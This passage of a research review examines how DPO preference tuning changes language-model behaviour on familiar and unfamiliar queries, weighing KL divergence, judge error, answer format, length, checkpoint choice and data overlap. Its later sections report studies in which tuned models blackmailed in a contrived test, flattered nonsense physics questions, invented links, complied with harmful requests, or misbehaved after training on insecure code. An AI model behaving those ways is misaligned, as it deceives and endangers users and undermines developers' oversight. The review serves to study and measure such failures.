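So the performance drop is smaller on cybercrime prompts, but the minimum KL is larger. This doesn't prove that the model changed more on those prompts, because the true KL on violence prompts could be far above its minimum. The cybercrime minimum was also calculated from very few unsafe responses before tuning. If the true rate of unsafe responses before tuning had been 2% instead of 0.22%, the minimum would be 0.44 nats, below the one for violence. But the scores are no reason to think that the model changed less on cybercrime prompts, unless change is measured by points lost or by the least probability that must have moved.

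### Does more change predict lower scores in practice?

The formula allows any relationship between change and lost performance, but real training might produce a regular one. If σf and ρ were usually similar from case to case, drops would be a fair guide to change. Several studies have compared drift (distance from the starting model) with forgetting (lost performance on tasks outside the new training). Most concern supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, not DPO.

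Shenfeld and colleagues make the best case for a regular relationship between KL and forgetting. They trained a small image classifier to recognise digits and clothing, then trained it further to label digits as even or odd, and measured forgetting as its loss of accuracy on clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one, so many labellings were perfectly accurate. The researchers calculated which of these was closest in KL to the original network's predictions and trained a network on it. That network forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers deliberately lowered KL without reducing accuracy on the new task.

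Their language-model experiments are less conclusive. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. KL left 29% of the variation in forgetting unexplained, which the researchers attribute to noisy estimates. The chemistry experiment included SimPO, which resembles DPO in comparing correct with incorrect responses but has no reference model. Its trade-off between learning and forgetting was similar to that of supervised fine-tuning. Here too, methods that reached the same accuracy changed the model's behaviour by different amounts, with SimPO producing a larger KL shift than reinforcement learning.

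*GFT* (2026) uses average KL on the training data as a stand-in for forgetting, and Khan and colleagues report that forgetting rose steadily with KL in their runs. Other results show a much weaker relationship.

In *Retaining by Doing*, KL and forgetting had a correlation of 0.52, so KL explained only about 27% of the variation in forgetting. The correlation comes from 18 runs, with two small models, three training tasks and three methods. Much of it reflects the contrast between reinforcement learning, which had low KL and little forgetting, and the two kinds of supervised fine-tuning. Without the six reinforcement-learning runs, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.37. In four of the six direct comparisons between the two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, the run with the larger KL forgot less. One run with a KL of 3.0 lost 14 points on other tasks, while another with a KL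 of 70.6 lost none.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, found no consistent relationship between KL per token on the training data and drops in performance on instruction-following and mathematics. They trained two models on new documents, either synthetic news or biomedical texts. Across the two models, two sets of documents and two tests, five of the eight correlations were positive and three were negative, ranging from −0.55 to +0.54. Each correlation used only six runs, so it would have to be stronger than about 0.81 before chance became an unlikely explanation. These results therefore neither confirm nor refute Shenfeld and colleagues' finding.

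Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, found training runs with nearly equal drift but very different retention. He trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base on school mathematics in several ways, including a deliberately harsh round of supervised fine-tuning. In two other runs, the model wrote partial solutions and learned from a fine-tuned model's continuations of them. Nie measured drift as the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of texts, using the words in the models' partial responses. He measured retention as the share of the original score that remained on two tests of general knowledge and truthfulness.

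| Training | Drift | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Mild supervised fine-tuning | 0.0096 | 100% |
| Harsh supervised fine-tuning | 0.0109 | 83% |
| Learning from the harshly tuned model | 0.0109 | 95% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0110 | 99% |
| Learning from the mildly tuned model | 0.0147 | 98% |

Three runs drifted equally far but kept 83%, 95% and 99% of their scores, and the run that drifted furthest kept 98%. However, all the runs used one very small model, and a drift measure based on words can miss changes in meaning. The prompts used to measure drift were also different from the questions on the retention tests. A better measure might show that those three runs drifted by different amounts.

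Even a perfect correlation in these studies would not show what unequal drops mean. The studies compare different training runs on the same tests, so runs that begin from the same model have the same starting scores and the same room to vary. The question about DPO involves different sets of queries after a single run, and both can differ between those sets. Shenfeld and colleagues also measure KL only on the new task, so although it can predict how much a model will lose elsewhere, it can't show whether the model changed more on the new task or on the old ones.

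Padmanabhan and colleagues report results from several tests after the same training run, and the losses were very uneven. After ordinary fine-tuning on the news documents, Llama 3.1 8B lost 17 points on instruction-following but less than 2 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. The more a score had risen between the pretrained model and the finished one, the more it fell during fine-tuning on the news documents, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in a fourth. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning pulls a model back towards its pretrained behaviour.

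Moving back towards pretrained behaviour can lower a model's score on one test and raise it on another. Qwen3-8B scored 56.5% on BIG-Bench Hard when it was only pretrained and 47.4% after its developers had finished training it. Fine-tuning the finished model on the news documents raised that score to 53.9% and lowered its instruction-following score from 85.5% to 75.5%. Both scores moved towards their pretrained values.

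## What else could make the two drops differ?

Even if DPO changed a model's behaviour equally on familiar and unfamiliar queries, the two drops could differ because of how researchers scored the responses, which checkpoints they compared or which questions they chose. Published work contains examples of all three problems, and some of their effects are larger than the differences in drops they might explain. Unequal starting scores can also make equal changes look unequal.

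### A judge that suits one domain better

A judge that often picks the wrong response makes real drops look smaller. Suppose a judge errs on a share e of comparisons, whichever response is better. If the model's true win rate is p, the measured win rate is (1 − e)p + e(1 − p), which equals e + (1 − 2e)p, so the measured drop is the true drop multiplied by 1 − 2e. If the true drop is 10 points on both kinds of query, and the judge errs 10% of the time in-domain and 30% of the time out-of-domain, the measured drops will be 8 points in-domain and 4 points out-of-domain.

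Judges' accuracy varies between domains. In *SecRespond* (2026), which tests AI agents on responding to computer break-ins, the model judges' scores correlated at 0.96 with a security expert's. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), which covers European human-rights cases, each of three model judges correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average of three human annotators. The annotators barely agreed with one another about how comprehensive the answers were, which may partly explain the weak correlation. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that judge models' rankings shifted by as many as 14 places between benchmarks, so a judge that works well in one domain may be a poor choice in another.

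A judge can also apply the wrong standard. Karouzos and colleagues asked their usual judge only which answer was more helpful, and suspected that it overlooked cookery answers written like engineering advice. They therefore tried a second judge, whose prompt also asked for a professional culinary persona and no out-of-place technical jargon. These are Llama's win rates on cookery questions before and after DPO on engineering preferences:

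| Supervised fine-tuning data | Usual judge | Change | Domain-aware judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 60.08 → 61.45 | +1.37 | 57.06 → 57.62 | +0.56 |
| Both | 60.68 → 58.80 | −1.88 | 60.24 → 60.94 | +0.70 |
| Cookery | 64.94 → 64.69 | −0.25 | 61.45 → 61.92 | +0.47 |

In the last two rows, a drop becomes a gain when the judge changes, but the shifts are small and some may be noise. Karouzos and colleagues emphasise that the models trained only on engineering lost 3 to 4 points under the stricter judge. But the supervised checkpoint lost 3.02 points and the DPO model 3.83, so most of that loss cancels out in a before-and-after comparison. The checkpoint fine-tuned on cookery answers also lost 3.49 points, so the stricter judge can't have been penalising only an engineering style.

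Researchers can test whether the judge is equally reliable in both domains by asking people who know each subject to compare responses from before and after tuning. Karouzos and colleagues ran a simpler check with 60 pairs of responses per domain. Individual annotators agreed with the judge 62–78% of the time on engineering and 62–80% on cookery, which is evidence against a large difference in the judge's error rates. But the annotators weren't required to have expertise in either subject, so they could have missed the same faults as the judge.

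### Right answers in the wrong format

Many tests use a program to grade answers, and the program may mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. Suppose DPO makes a model explain its answers more on every query. Its score may then fall on a test that accepts only a single letter, but stay the same on a test where a judge reads the whole response.

In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a severe case of models failing to follow the required answer format. They adapted two Qwen3 models to Cantonese in several stages, including supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. In multiple-choice tests, they told the models to reply with only the letter of the right option. The share of answers that did so fell from 99% before supervised fine-tuning to 70% after it and 10% after DPO.

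On 84 questions about Hong Kong law, the larger model's score fell from 89.29% to 77.38%, or from 75 right answers to 65. Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop to 29 responses that didn't start with an option letter, where the marking program looked for one. Only 55 responses did start with a letter, so the program must have marked at least ten of the other 29 correct. That leaves at most 19 right answers that it could have failed for their format, which is still enough to explain the drop of ten.

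The researchers traced the problem to their preference pairs. Their selection procedure favoured long responses and required the chosen answer to be longer than the rejected one, but gave no credit for following instructions.

Scores can be a poor measure of how much a model changed, as the larger model's other results show. During DPO, its average moved by less than 2.5 points in four of the five benchmark categories, even though most of its answers had changed format. Its score in the fifth category, an English general-knowledge test called MMLU, rose by 15.9 points. Cheng and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model finishing more of its answers. The share of MMLU responses that hit the length limit fell from 33.7% to 7.9%.

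Format failures are easy to find by counting the answers that the program couldn't read on each set of queries, before and after tuning. Researchers can then have a person or another model extract the intended answers and check whether the two drops become more similar.

### Longer responses

DPO often makes responses longer, which can help in one domain and hurt in another. For example, a longer answer to an engineering question may look more helpful, but a longer summary may look worse.

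Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, tuned Pythia-2.8B on dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. The chosen responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones (79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogues, and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries), yet standard DPO produced responses about twice as long on average. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of its variance on responses that the tuned models wrote.

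DPO's loss may be a cause as well as the data. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that the loss depends on length because it sums log ratios over every token.

Length can also hide continuing change. In one of Park and colleagues' dialogue runs, responses nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and the win rate peaked there. KL and length kept rising over the rest of the two passes, but the win rate didn't. Anyone who looked only at win rates might have thought the model had stopped changing.

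Human judges can also favor longer responses. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, trained an Arabic–English model on answers that experts had prepared to reflect Islamic ethical traditions. Its responses averaged 340 words, compared with 152 for the baseline model, and in blind comparisons it was more likely to win the longer its response was relative to the competing one (a correlation of 0.355). The assessors were told to value completeness, so the longer responses may have deserved to win.

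A limit on answer length can create the opposite problem by cutting off longer answers. Karouzos and colleagues capped answers to engineering and cookery questions at 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. If DPO lengthened OLMo's answers more on cookery than on engineering, the cap would have cut off more of its cookery answers, which might help explain the larger drop on cookery. They don't report the answer lengths needed to check this.

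Researchers can test for a length effect by comparing win rates among responses of similar length, or by repeating the run with a penalty on length. Park and colleagues used a length penalty. Some of their penalised models wrote responses of the same average length as ordinary DPO models with a larger β, but had higher win rates and were further from the reference model in KL. Models that match in length can therefore differ in how much their behaviour has changed, so researchers have to measure both.

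### Changes made before DPO

If "before" means a checkpoint from before supervised fine-tuning, a drop that looks like DPO's work may belong mostly to the earlier stage. Two categories from Cheng and colleagues' larger model show how misleading this can be:

| Category | Before supervised fine-tuning | After it | After DPO | Total drop | Drop during DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic and professional | 85.59 | 70.29 | 68.82 | 16.77 | 1.47 |
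| Cultural | 70.24 | 69.05 | 67.86 | 2.38 | 1.19 |

The total drop is seven times as large in the first category, but the drops during DPO are nearly equal. Across all five categories, the average fell by 10.19 points over the two stages, even though DPO raised it by 2.27. The table therefore shows that a total drop can differ greatly from the change during DPO. It isn't evidence about familiar and unfamiliar queries, because Cheng and colleagues didn't sort the categories by how closely they resembled the preference data.

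Sencar and colleagues avoided the problem by training three models. The baseline went through an existing pipeline of supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The second model added expert-prepared answers to the supervised stage, and the third also added expert preference pairs to the DPO stage. When assessors compared the second model with the baseline, they preferred the second model in 51.3% of judgements and the baseline in 14.4%. When they compared the third model with the second, they preferred the third in 28.0% and the second in 20.9%, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.166).

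Someone who compared only the third model with the baseline might have credited the new preference pairs with an improvement that came mostly from the supervised answers. The experiment doesn't show that DPO as a whole did little, because all three models were trained with it and the new pairs made up less than 3% of the preference data. Measuring both drops relative to the reference model isolates DPO's effect.

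### How researchers choose checkpoints

A training run produces many checkpoints, and choosing a tuned checkpoint by its score on one set of queries makes the drop on that set look smaller. For its reinforcement-learning experiments, *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) selected the checkpoints with the best in-domain performance. *WinDOM* (2026), which trains small models to find items on a computer screen, took its headline scores from the checkpoint with the best out-of-domain average.

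Choosing the DPO checkpoint by its in-domain score therefore can't explain a larger in-domain drop, but choosing the reference model by its in-domain score can, because supervised fine-tuning may already have caused much of the performance loss on unfamiliar queries.

*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of damage in a card game where the model must combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-domain test. Out-of-domain accuracy peaked early in supervised fine-tuning and then declined, while in-domain accuracy kept improving. The in-domain loss also kept falling, so the peak could not be detected from it.

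The researchers saw the same pattern when they trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematical reasoning and tested it on other benchmarks. Its average out-of-domain score was 55.26% at the peak, 51.11% at the end of supervised fine-tuning and 54.64% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning thus raised the score by 3.5 points but left it 0.6 points below the peak. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning restored up to 99% of the lost out-of-domain performance for a Qwen model on the card game, and up to 85% for a Llama model.

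Neither study used DPO, but the same thing could happen with any second stage. If the reference model has already lost most of what it could lose on unfamiliar queries, DPO may lower its score on them only slightly, however much it changes the responses. Plotting both scores for every checkpoint, from the start of supervised fine-tuning onwards, would show whether this had happened. Researchers can't pick a convenient DPO checkpoint if they fix the length of training in advance, and Karouzos and colleagues achieve much the same by always using the final checkpoint.

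### Noise and regression to the mean

Two drops can each be statistically significant even when the difference between them is not. Suppose the invented model, whose score fell by 10 points in-domain and 5 out-of-domain, answered 500 questions once each on each test. In-domain, 15% of answers went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right; out-of-domain, 10% and 5% did. The standard errors of the two drops are then 1.9 and 1.7 points, so both drops are significant. But the difference between them has a standard error of 2.6 points and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 10.1, which includes zero.

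Choosing the checkpoint with the best score biases that score upward. If ten checkpoints each have a true accuracy of 80%, and their errors on 500 questions are independent, the highest score will be about 2.8 points too high on average. In practice the bias is usually smaller, because checkpoints from one run tend to get the same questions right.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated that this bias ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points for the top-ranked models on 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the two leaders among 173 models scored 79.2%, and the researchers attribute 0.9 points of that score to luck.

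Luck in the reference model's score can make the in-domain drop look larger. If developers chose that model for its high in-domain score, some of the score came from lucky responses that it wouldn't give again. When they test the tuned model with fresh responses, the in-domain score falls even if DPO did nothing. The out-of-domain score isn't inflated this way, because nobody used it to choose the model.

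Part of Xu and colleagues' remedy, choosing the model using half of the questions and scoring it on the other half, also works as a check here. Repeating the DPO run with different random seeds would show how much the difference between the drops varies by chance.

### Test queries that resemble the training data

A set of queries labelled "out-of-domain" may overlap the preference data. If so, DPO has trained the model on preferred responses to some of the test queries, or to very similar ones. This may keep the score from dropping as much, even if the responses change as much as they do in-domain. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes between exact copies of test questions, rewordings, and different questions from the same source.

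Rewordings are the hardest to catch, because the usual checks look for shared strings of words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for rewordings in the data used for the later stages of Olmo 3's training. They also fine-tuned models on reworded benchmark questions. The models improved even on questions from the same benchmark that had no rewording in the training data, but not on related benchmarks. Fine-tuning on questions that were only similar in topic had no such effect.

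Preference datasets can contain test questions, but training on them doesn't always raise scores. *UltraFeedback* (2023) reports removing 48 overlapping examples after checking a few test sets, and advises users to check any others. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) lists 811 prompts in the UltraFeedback dataset that come from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Training on those prompts alone lowered a model's truthfulness score from 56.6 to 55.7, while training on all of UltraFeedback raised it to 69.3. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that reward models scored higher after preference pairs whose prompts overlapped the test were removed.

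An audit can show whether the training and test data overlap enough to matter. *SmolTulu* (2024) compared a DPO dataset with 17 benchmarks and found overlap below 1% for 15 of them, with a maximum of 2.72%. Sencar and colleagues used embeddings to find the training prompts closest to each of their 150 test prompts. After reading the matches, they judged six test prompts to be close rewordings and calculated that removing those six could lower their main win rate by at most two points. The same method would work for an out-of-domain test, where the drop could be recalculated without the close matches.

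### An experiment to separate the explanations

One experiment could test all these explanations. Researchers would fine-tune a model on a mixture of engineering and cookery answers, then freeze it as the reference model. They would run DPO on engineering preferences with several values of β and several random seeds, saving checkpoints, and then do the same with cookery preferences. Each subject would be in-domain in half of the runs and out-of-domain in the other half, so the researchers could separate the effect of familiarity from any peculiarity of the subject or its judge.

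The two test sets need the same average starting score and the same spread of success rates across questions, because sets with the same average can still differ in how much room each question's score has to change. The researchers would estimate each question's success rate by sampling perhaps 20 responses from the reference model, then choose questions so that the two sets have similar rates.

If researchers match the two sets of questions by the model's score before tuning, they need fresh responses to measure the "before" scores. Suppose the model averages 80% on one pool of questions and 60% on the other, and the researchers pick questions from both on which it scored about 70%. In the first pool, they will tend to pick questions on which the model was unlucky, and in the second, questions on which it was lucky. When they sample again, the score will tend to rise on the first set and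 fall on the second, even without any tuning.

Matching the starting scores also removes the ambiguity about units that affected the OLMo safety run. If two scores start at 70% and one falls to 60% while the other falls to 65%, the first has fallen further whether researchers measure the drop in percentage points, as a percentage of the starting score, or in odds.

At every checkpoint, the researchers would record the score, the KL per response and per token, the response length and the share of unreadable answers. Park and colleagues came close to this design by measuring length, win rate and KL together for several values of β, but they tested each model only on prompts from the dataset it was tuned on.

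The key statistic is the interaction between domain and tuning:

interaction = (out-of-domain after − before) − (in-domain after − before)

Subtracting the out-of-domain drop from the in-domain drop gives a positive value if the score fell less out-of-domain. KL is zero before tuning, so the matching figure for behavioural change is the out-of-domain KL minus the in-domain KL. Resampling both the questions and the training runs gives a confidence interval for each difference.

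The explanations predict different results:

| Main explanation | KL | Drops in score | What removes the difference between the drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model changed less out-of-domain | Lower out-of-domain at every β | Equal wherever KL is equal | Comparing checkpoints with equal KL |
| Judge, format or length | Similar on both sets | Unequal even where KL is equal, usually more so at small β | Expert judges, tolerant marking or controls for length |
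| Supervised fine-tuning | Similar on both sets | Unequal only when measured from an earlier checkpoint | Measuring from the reference model |
| Selection or noise | Similar on both sets | Difference varies between seeds, with no steady trend as β falls | New questions and new runs |
| Overlap with training data | Similar, or higher out-of-domain | Smaller out-of-domain mainly because of the overlapping queries | Removing those queries |

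More than one explanation may be partly right, and varying β lets us divide the difference between them. Suppose that at β = 0.1 the score falls by 10 points in-domain, with a KL of 4 nats, and by 5 points out-of-domain, with a KL of 2 nats. Raising β to 0.3 lowers the in-domain KL to 2 nats, the same as the original out-of-domain KL, and reduces the in-domain drop to 7 points. The smaller behavioural change then accounts for 3 of the 5 points between the original drops, and something else must account for the other 2.

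A larger β might affect the kind of change as well as its size, which would make this calculation unreliable. The researchers could check this with an earlier checkpoint from the β = 0.1 run, taken when its in-domain KL was 2 nats. If its in-domain score had also fallen by about 7 points, they could be more confident in the split.

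## What does a smaller out-of-domain change say about a failure to generalise?

Whether a smaller behavioural change on out-of-domain queries is good or bad depends on whether developers wanted the change to apply there. They want honesty and refusals of dangerous requests to carry over to every subject, but not a side effect such as a habit of flattery. A model can score low out of domain because it behaved as it did before tuning, changed in the wrong way, or applied what it learned to queries where it isn't appropriate, and the score alone doesn't distinguish between these causes.

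### One score, three failures

Suppose developers use DPO to make a model refuse harmful requests about chemistry. They then test it on 100 requests about computer security, half of them harmful and half harmless. The model scores a point when it refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one. Here are three invented outcomes:

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score | Responses that changed |
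|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 10 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 58% | – |
| No transfer | 10 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 58% | Almost none |
| Wrong change | 10 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 58% | At least 40 |
| Unwanted spread | 45 of 50 | 13 of 50 | 58% | At least 70 |

With no transfer, the model treats security requests as it did before DPO. With a wrong change, it adopts the tone of a refusal, opening its replies to the other 40 harmful requests with a stern warning, but still gives the instructions. With unwanted spread, it refuses nearly every harmful request but also 37 harmless ones, such as one asking how to kill a frozen program.

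The model barely changed on unfamiliar queries only in the no-transfer case, so a measure such as KL divergence would distinguish that case from the other two. Separate refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests would reveal the unwanted spread, but someone would have to read the responses to notice the warnings.

### When less transfer is better

Wanted behaviour can transfer far beyond the training domain. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI supplemented a standard reinforcement-learning run with a small set of realistic conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. For comparison, they trained another model from the same starting point with the same amount of computing power.

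The model with the extra data did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, which covered topics including deception, harmful advice and mental health. If the data had made no difference, the model would have done better on about half. Scores on related evaluations tend to move together, so the 44 wins are weaker evidence than 44 independent results would be, but they are still well over half.

The gains also extended beyond the training subject. When the extra conversations were only about health, the model improved on tests of deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a scoring system). When the conversations excluded health and science, it still improved on health evaluations. For traits like these, a small change outside the training subject would have been disappointing.

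In another experiment, the researchers hoped for as little transfer as possible. They fine-tuned two models on inaccurate medical advice, one that had gone through the reinforcement learning on beneficial traits and one with no reinforcement learning. The model without reinforcement learning became much worse on health and on alignment tests unrelated to health. The other model declined somewhat less on health and far less on the unrelated tests.

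Here a small drop on unfamiliar queries was a success, because the training was harmful. But Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the protection may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the beneficial traits.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, also found desirable transfer. They had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy, and refine them using results from safety benchmarks. The strongest methods reduced the failures on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

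These experiments measured good and bad behaviour, not how far the models moved from their starting points. One DPO run can have both wanted and unwanted effects, such as making a model more honest and more flattering. If its effect on unfamiliar queries is weak, both changes will be small there, and KL combines them into a single number. Developers therefore have to measure each trait separately to decide whether a small change is desirable.

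### When the behaviour doesn't transfer

The clearest published case of weak transfer after DPO is still LLaMA-2 on the FAVA prompts, where Yuan, Chen and colleagues counted far fewer shifted tokens than in biographies. Even there, the share of supported facts rose slightly, so some of the training carried over.

Weak transfer can have different causes. Training may favour the wanted behaviour less strongly on unfamiliar queries, for instance because the network represents them very differently from the training queries. Or it may favour that behaviour just as strongly but have little effect, because the model hardly ever shows it on those queries.

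*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses how traits spread using the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average of a trait. For a single query, the equation takes the same form as the earlier formula for a change in score. Let s(y) be 1 if response y shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't. Then

change in trait rate = Cov(w, s)

where w is again the number of times more probable tuning made each response. A trait becomes more common if the responses that show it gained probability, even if nobody meant to reward the trait. If none of the model's responses shows the trait, s is always 0 and the covariance is zero too.

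The researchers tested this in a simulation. They rewarded responses for quality and gave some of them a trait that correlated with quality but earned no reward itself. The equation closely tracked how common the trait became. When no response had the trait, training could not change its rate, however strongly the trait would have correlated with reward.

Training also raises a trait's rate by only a few percentage points when the trait starts out rare. The same shift in log-odds that raises a model's rate of admitting uncertainty from 50% to 88% on familiar queries would raise a rate of 1% on unfamiliar ones to only 7%.

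Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) has a similar aim. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. Researchers could use such measurements to tell whether a trait stayed rare because nothing favoured it or because the model seldom showed it. But the framework describes reinforcement learning, so researchers would have to check separately whether it works for DPO's fixed pairs.

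If the training data don't make clear how to behave in some situation, a model may also fall back on what it learned earlier. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examines three behaviours of Gemini models after supervised fine-tuning: expressing negative emotion when users repeatedly told them they were wrong, doubting that the year was 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test.

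The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on data made for Olmo 3, an open model. The resulting model still expressed more negative emotion than an Olmo model trained on the same data. The difference must come from the pretrained models, and a likely reason is that the data contained too little about how to react to repeated criticism.

Other traits may also predate preference tuning. According to Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The researchers limit this claim to Gemini.

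If the same is true of a model that developers then tune with DPO, its refusals on unfamiliar queries come mostly from earlier training, and a small change in its behaviour on those queries preserves them. A bad habit from earlier training would also survive. In that case, the small change is a failure of DPO only if the preference pairs were supposed to remove the habit.

### When the model changes in the wrong way

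LLaMA-3's accuracy on false-premise questions fell by 26.9 points after DPO on biographies, so a lack of change does not explain its poor result on them. Le and colleagues link poor transfer to too much change inside the network, the opposite of the explanation that the model changed less.

They used a "weak-to-strong" set-up, which imitates people supervising a system more capable than themselves. They trained a small reward model on correct preference labels, had it label new pairs, and then trained a larger model on those labels. They suspected that this training shifted the larger model's internal representations towards peculiarities of the one dataset.

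The proposed remedy, ANCHOR, adds a loss penalty proportional to the average squared distance between the model's final-layer activations on each response and those of a frozen copy from before training. It resembles the β in DPO, but restrains activations instead of probabilities.

The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each Llama reward model ranked the better response higher. Guessing would give 50%. The models in the first four rows learned from pairs in the HelpSteer3 dataset.

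| Reward model | HelpSteer3 (in-domain) | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 74.03 | 52.96 | 63.89 |
| Larger model, teacher's labels | 75.74 | 54.42 | 68.69 |
| Larger model, teacher's labels and ANCHOR | 77.60 | 61.15 | 71.82 |
| Larger model, correct labels | 79.34 | 60.98 | 73.50 |
| Larger model, correct labels from the test dataset | 79.34 | 72.64 | 77.31 |

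ANCHOR raised accuracy by 6.7 points on Anthropic's dataset and by 3.1 on UltraFeedback. If the larger model had transferred poorly because it changed too little, holding it closer to its starting point should have lowered these scores.

Less drift was not always better, though. Le and colleagues tried three strengths of penalty, and the weakest, which let the activations move a moderate distance from the frozen copy's, worked best. The strongest kept them closest but left the model too little freedom to learn the preferences.

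Drift caused by the teacher's labels also accounts for only a small part of the failure to generalise. Across all the out-of-domain tests, the larger models trained without ANCHOR scored an average of 6.37 points below models trained on correct labels from the test dataset. The gap was still 5.22 points when the larger models learned from correct labels in their own training dataset, and 5.45 points when they were trained with ANCHOR.

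Much of the rest may come from differences between the datasets. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's dataset, and the annotators followed different procedures. With Qwen instead of Llama, ANCHOR lowered accuracy on Anthropic's dataset from 59.39% to 56.82%. Even the Qwen model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels scored 58.40%, below its small teacher's 59.43%.

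Le and colleagues show that excessive drift can harm transfer, but they don't present drift as the only cause of poor transfer. Their models score responses instead of writing them, so the experiment doesn't show how often drift harms transfer after DPO.

*Predictive Data Debugging*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, gives an example from DPO itself. Goodfire used DPO to tune a model on Dolci, the set of about 260,000 preference pairs behind the Olmo models. When users asked for resources on sensitive topics, the tuned model gave many more links than before, and almost all of them were invented. A count of links would therefore wrongly suggest that the model had become more helpful.

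### When the change spreads too far

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, the paper behind Goodfire's post, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such side effects before running DPO. They ran the chosen and rejected responses from Dolci through a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into separate features, many of which match recognisable concepts. If a group of related features was more active in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones, they predicted that DPO would make it more active in the model's own responses.

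They then ran DPO on a Llama-3.1-8B model and compared its responses before and after. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes across groups of features, but 58% when they were about changes on one kind of prompt. Each kind often made up only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs, which may be too few to have a noticeable effect.

The prompts in this comparison came from Dolci, so these figures are for in-domain queries. In a separate experiment, the researchers tested whether traits spread to other prompts. They rewrote 5% of the responses in the supervised fine-tuning data to show a trait, such as cheerfulness, formality or an urge to mention goblins. They also replaced 5% of the preference pairs with pairs in which only the chosen response had the trait.

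Afterwards, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses to standard benchmark questions unrelated to goblins. The other traits spread too, often to different degrees on the two sets of test prompts. The researchers introduced the traits in both stages of training because preference tuning can hardly strengthen a trait that the model never shows. They measured how often each trait appeared after each stage, which separates the effect of DPO from that of supervised fine-tuning.

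DPO on Dolci improved the model's general performance but made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, a more serious side effect that nobody had planted. For example, when a user asked about illegally modifying a handgun and said it was research for a thriller, the model refused before DPO and tried to comply afterwards.

According to an account published in September 2026 by Ai2, the institute that develops Olmo, Goodfire traced part of the problem to pairs in which the chosen response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. The model therefore learned some of this behaviour from direct examples. By contrast, goblins were not relevant to any of the benchmark questions.

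Preference tuning can change a model's behaviour on so narrow a set of queries that ordinary tests don't detect it. Goodfire expected DPO to make the model more sycophantic, but average sycophancy on its tests barely changed. The increase appeared only when users sent nonsensical or pseudo-profound questions about physics, which the tuned model praised and the earlier model answered neutrally. The small average change was partly reassuring, because the flattery had not spread everywhere, but it also obscured the increase on these questions.

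A small amount of narrow training can, however, have wide effects. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe earlier work in which models trained to write insecure code began to behave badly in unrelated situations.

Google DeepMind's experiments on Gemini had a similarly surprising result. The researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts with responses from other models, then switched to a Gemini model's responses for 89 prompts from a safety dataset that at least one of the models had refused. The switch made blackmail more common in the contrived test, although it affected less than 1% of the data.

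### Which remedy fits which failure

Fixing one failure can make another worse. For example, a stricter limit on drift may stop a behaviour from spreading where it isn't wanted, but it will also hold back a wanted behaviour that already transfers too weakly.

| Failure | Sign on unfamiliar queries | Remedy | Where it may not work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | Responses close to the reference model's | Broader preference data | The model never shows the behaviour on those queries |
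| Wrong change | New responses, but no more of the wanted behaviour | Limits on drift, or corrected pairs | Correct preferences from the training domain also transfer badly |
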